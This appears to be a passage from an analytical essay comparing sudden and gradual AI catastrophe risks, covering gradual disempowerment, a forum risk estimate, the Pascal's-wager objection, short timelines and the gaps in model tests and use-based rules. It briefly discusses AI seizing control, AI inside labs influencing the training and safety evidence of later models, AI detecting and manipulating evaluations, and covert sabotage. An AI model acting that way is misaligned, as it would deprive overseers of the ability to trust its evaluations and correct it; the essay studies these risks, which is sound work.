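The rise in cyberattacks in autumn 2026 favours the deployment-driven account, because attackers mostly used older models and familiar methods. But none of those attacks was a global catastrophe. Astra has also been in wide use for three months without causing one. This is only weak evidence against OpenAI's threshold, because the company added protections and such catastrophes are rare.

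Supporters of either account could explain away almost any result. Those who favor a threshold can say it was set too low if nothing terrible happens after a system crosses it, and those who expect gradual harm can say the damage is still building up if heavy use of AI causes no visible trouble. A fair test requires people to commit to a prediction beforehand, which is hard when the thresholds keep changing. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, and its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May. It admits that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The revisions may well be improvements, but they make it harder to predict what should happen after a system crosses a threshold.

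### Sudden disasters and slow ones

People often assume that strong AI would cause a sudden disaster and weak AI a slow one. Whether a disaster is sudden and whether it requires human-level AI are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | AI below human level | AI at or above human level |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A false warning helps to start a nuclear war | A superintelligent system seizes control |
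| Gradual | Repeated failures weaken societies until a crisis breaks them | AI replaces people until they have little influence left |

The confusion comes partly from how researchers have framed the subject. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord's view that an existential catastrophe is "a single decisive event", and defines the decisive hypothesis as being about abrupt disasters caused by superintelligence. The accumulative hypothesis therefore differs from it in both speed and the kind of AI involved. However, Kasirzadeh says in a note that the argument would also hold for narrower AI with extreme abilities.

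*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the least familiar combination, at the bottom right of the table. It argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without any AI system attacking them or seizing power. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can fill these roles better and more cheaply, organisations that keep relying on people will tend to lose to those that don't. Governments can then collect their revenue from AI companies and have less reason to care what citizens want. Companies that grow rich from AI can also influence laws and culture, so as people lose economic influence, they find it harder to defend their influence elsewhere.

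Oil states are a rough historical comparison. A ruler who lives on oil money needs taxpayers less and can often ignore them. Norway shows that this isn't inevitable, but it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil.

This account doesn't require any sudden change, but it does depend on AI that can replace people nearly everywhere. If AI took over 40% of paid work, the people doing the other 60% could still halt a country by striking. Even at 95%, the remaining workers would have great power if they ran the electricity grid. The loss of influence becomes hard to reverse only when people no longer do any essential work, including policing. Specialised systems might reach that point without any one of them matching a human at everything, but together they would have to cover almost everything people do.

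Today's AI could still start the process. If it weakens workers' bargaining power or helps governments watch their citizens, people may have less influence left when more capable systems arrive. The permanent outcome that Kulveit and colleagues fear is still a threshold risk, although a society could take decades to cross the threshold.

### An estimate that splits the risk in half

AI that people fully control could also contribute to a catastrophe after human-level AI arrives. In May 2023, a team writing on an online forum tried to estimate how much of the risk comes from loss of control. Assuming that someone develops AGI by 2070, they arrived at these probabilities:

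| | Loss of control | Other routes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent catastrophe | 5.7% | 6.0% | 11.7% |
| Recoverable catastrophe | 3.3% | 10.9% | 14.3% |
| Any catastrophe | 9.1% | 16.9% | 26.0% |

The small differences in the sums are due to rounding. The other routes include an engineered pandemic and a nuclear war, in cases where the AI does what its users want.

The team estimated that other routes were nearly twice as likely as loss of control to lead to a global catastrophe. But they judged that 63% of catastrophes from loss of control would be permanent, compared with 36% of the others, so the risk of a permanent catastrophe is split almost equally between the two. Someone who cares about global catastrophes in general therefore has more reason to look beyond loss of control than someone who cares only about existential ones.

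The numbers are too uncertain to support anything more precise. The team took the total of 26% from public forecasts and a model of when AGI will arrive. They then divided it up using their own guesses about how fiercely companies and states would compete, how fast AI would improve, how many powerful systems there would be and whether those systems would share human goals. The team reports that reviewers of a similar exercise gave answers that differed by a factor of about a million, so a gap of 0.3 percentage points is too small to be meaningful.

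The estimate also assumes AGI from the start, so it can't show that half the danger comes from AI below human level. Some of the underlying risk exists without AGI. The team cite an earlier estimate of a 0.38% chance each year of a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia, with an 11% chance that it would cause a severe nuclear winter. Together these imply about a 0.04% chance each year of a severe nuclear winter from such an exchange. The forum estimate doesn't cover how much today's AI adds to that risk.

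### Which danger deserves more attention

In May 2023, many leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

The case for concentrating on extinction depends heavily on scale. Extinction would kill about 8 billion people, 800 times as many as a catastrophe that kills 10 million. Counting only people now alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction is therefore as bad as an 80% chance of the smaller catastrophe:

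*0.001 × 8 billion = 0.8 × 10 million = 8 million deaths on average*

Anyone who also counts the people who would never be born will give extinction far more weight. On that view, even a small risk of superintelligence killing everyone could outweigh all the harm from weaker AI.

In the *Noema* essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, the AI researchers Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues reply that this is a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. If the possible loss is large enough, any probability above zero seems to justify any sacrifice. They think that governments have limited time and money, and that a campaign to prevent extinction would draw both away from addressing surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. They accept that AI could be involved in the deaths of millions of people,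 for example through a connection to nuclear weapons, but they consider a flawed, fairly unintelligent system more likely to cause this than a superintelligent one.

The comparison with Pascal is a little unfair, because 8 billion deaths is a finite number. If the chance of extinction in the example above were one in a million, the expected toll would be 8,000 deaths, the same as for a 0.08% chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million. The calculation can favor either risk depending on the probabilities used, and nobody has reliable ones. It also leaves out how much extra effort would reduce each risk. A small risk that governments know how to reduce may deserve money before a large one they can't influence.

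Richards and colleagues have a better argument for waiting. AI depends on people to mine its metals, build its chips and run its power stations, so a system that killed them would soon stop working. Automating all of that would take a long time and require great advances in robotics. People could notice the danger and intervene at each major step.

The checkpoints for physical infrastructure do seem real, since nobody could secretly automate the world's mines, but software has fewer. Zinner reports that Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own development until after it happened. If the company doing the research can miss a checkpoint, a government probably would too.

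*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about AI causing a catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophes, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them more to begin with. This counts against the simplest version of the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. It doesn't show what happens in a parliament, where time spent on one bill is taken from others.

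Many people worry about both weak and strong AI systems. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, for example, include a link in their graph from today's arms race to the future risk from unaligned AGI. Richards and colleagues do not want to end research on extinction, and they support work on the problem of AI manipulating people, which would help with both kinds of system. Keeping AI out of nuclear command also appeals to both sides. The choice is harder when a measure reduces one danger but increases another. Restricting the open release of models might keep dangerous abilities away from attackers, but Richards and colleagues worry that it would also make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

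### If human-level AI arrives soon

Short timelines, meaning forecasts that human-level AI is only a few years away, seem to make work on the slower danger from today's AI a waste of time. Suppose the use of today's AI adds 0.1% a year to the risk of a global catastrophe, and a dangerously capable system that carries a 10% chance of disaster is certain to arrive after three years. The use of today's AI would add about 2% over twenty years, but only 0.3% in the three years before that system arrives.

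This overlooks the effect of today's AI on the 10% risk from stronger AI. If current use raised that risk to 11%, the one-point increase would be more than three times the direct risk of 0.3%. Current use would then matter mainly through its effect on the conditions in which stronger AI arrives.

Using weaker AI systems now could plausibly increase the risk from later, more powerful ones. Anthropic is concerned that AI systems used heavily inside AI companies may have opportunities to influence how developers train later models and the evidence developers use to judge whether those models are safe. Governments that get used to skipping tests in a race over targeting software may also skip them for more powerful systems. Present use could also reduce later risk, since each failure of a weak system gives engineers a chance to learn before failures become more dangerous.

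Some slow mechanisms will make no difference to how well anyone handles superintelligence. For example, three years of emissions from data centres would warm the planet by about 0.0005°C. Short timelines are therefore a good reason to worry less about AI's electricity use, but not about AI in military headquarters or mistrust between the United States and China.

The forecasts could be wrong as well. In 2025, Brookings cited a survey in which 76% of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence, and it concluded that there was plenty of time. Sixteen months later, Anthropic told investors that it expected AI to double the pace of progress. Research could speed up without producing human-level AI, and progress could still slow down, but confident forecasts in both directions have often been wrong. Someone who thought AGI was equally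 likely to arrive in three years or in twenty would estimate the direct risk from today's AI at about 1.1%, which is too much to ignore. Some of that risk would remain after AGI arrives, because weaker systems will stay in use.

### What tests and rules each miss

Most companies check for dangerous abilities by testing a model before they release it. These tests can show whether the model finds software flaws or gives good advice about viruses, but not how many officers will rely on it in two years, how closely they will check its work, or whether every hospital in a region will buy it.

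The way a chatbot is used can greatly affect how much it persuades people. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, one open conversation with a chatbot changed opinions far more than eight weeks of covert argument did. A test of persuasive ability would have suggested the larger change, but the effect on society depends on which kind of conversation people have. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025 and now deals with it by restricting political campaigning and investigating misuse, while Google DeepMind added a threshold for manipulation. Both choices are defensible, because the danger depends on both the ability and how it is used.

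Tests also become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate tests. When it revised its policy in 2024, the company said the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large a safety margin to leave below a threshold.

Rules about use have the opposite weakness, because lawmakers have to know about a use before they can regulate it. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, sorted AI systems mainly by purpose, such as hiring or policing. Chatbots that could do many different jobs did not fit these categories, so lawmakers had to add separate rules for general-purpose models. Even a perfect rule about how hospitals use AI would not protect a hospital from a criminal whose model can find unknown flaws in the hospital's network. That would require a check on the model itself or better defences.

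Some of the most dangerous uses fall outside both kinds of rule. The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to a program that interprets satellite images for a nuclear-armed state. A test for biological or hacking skills would also not show whether that program mistakes an exercise for an attack.

Anthropic's policy contains one attempt to combine the approaches. Its thresholds are listed under the heading "Capability or usage threshold". The entry on sabotage applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets and that have only a "moderate capacity" for acting on their own and in secret. A fairly ordinary model could meet that description if an organisation gave it enough access. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies and later, perhaps, in governments.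 Applying it in governments would require knowing how much officials depend on the system and what it can access. The developer will often lack that information when the customer runs the model on a classified network, so the armed forces would have to assess this themselves.
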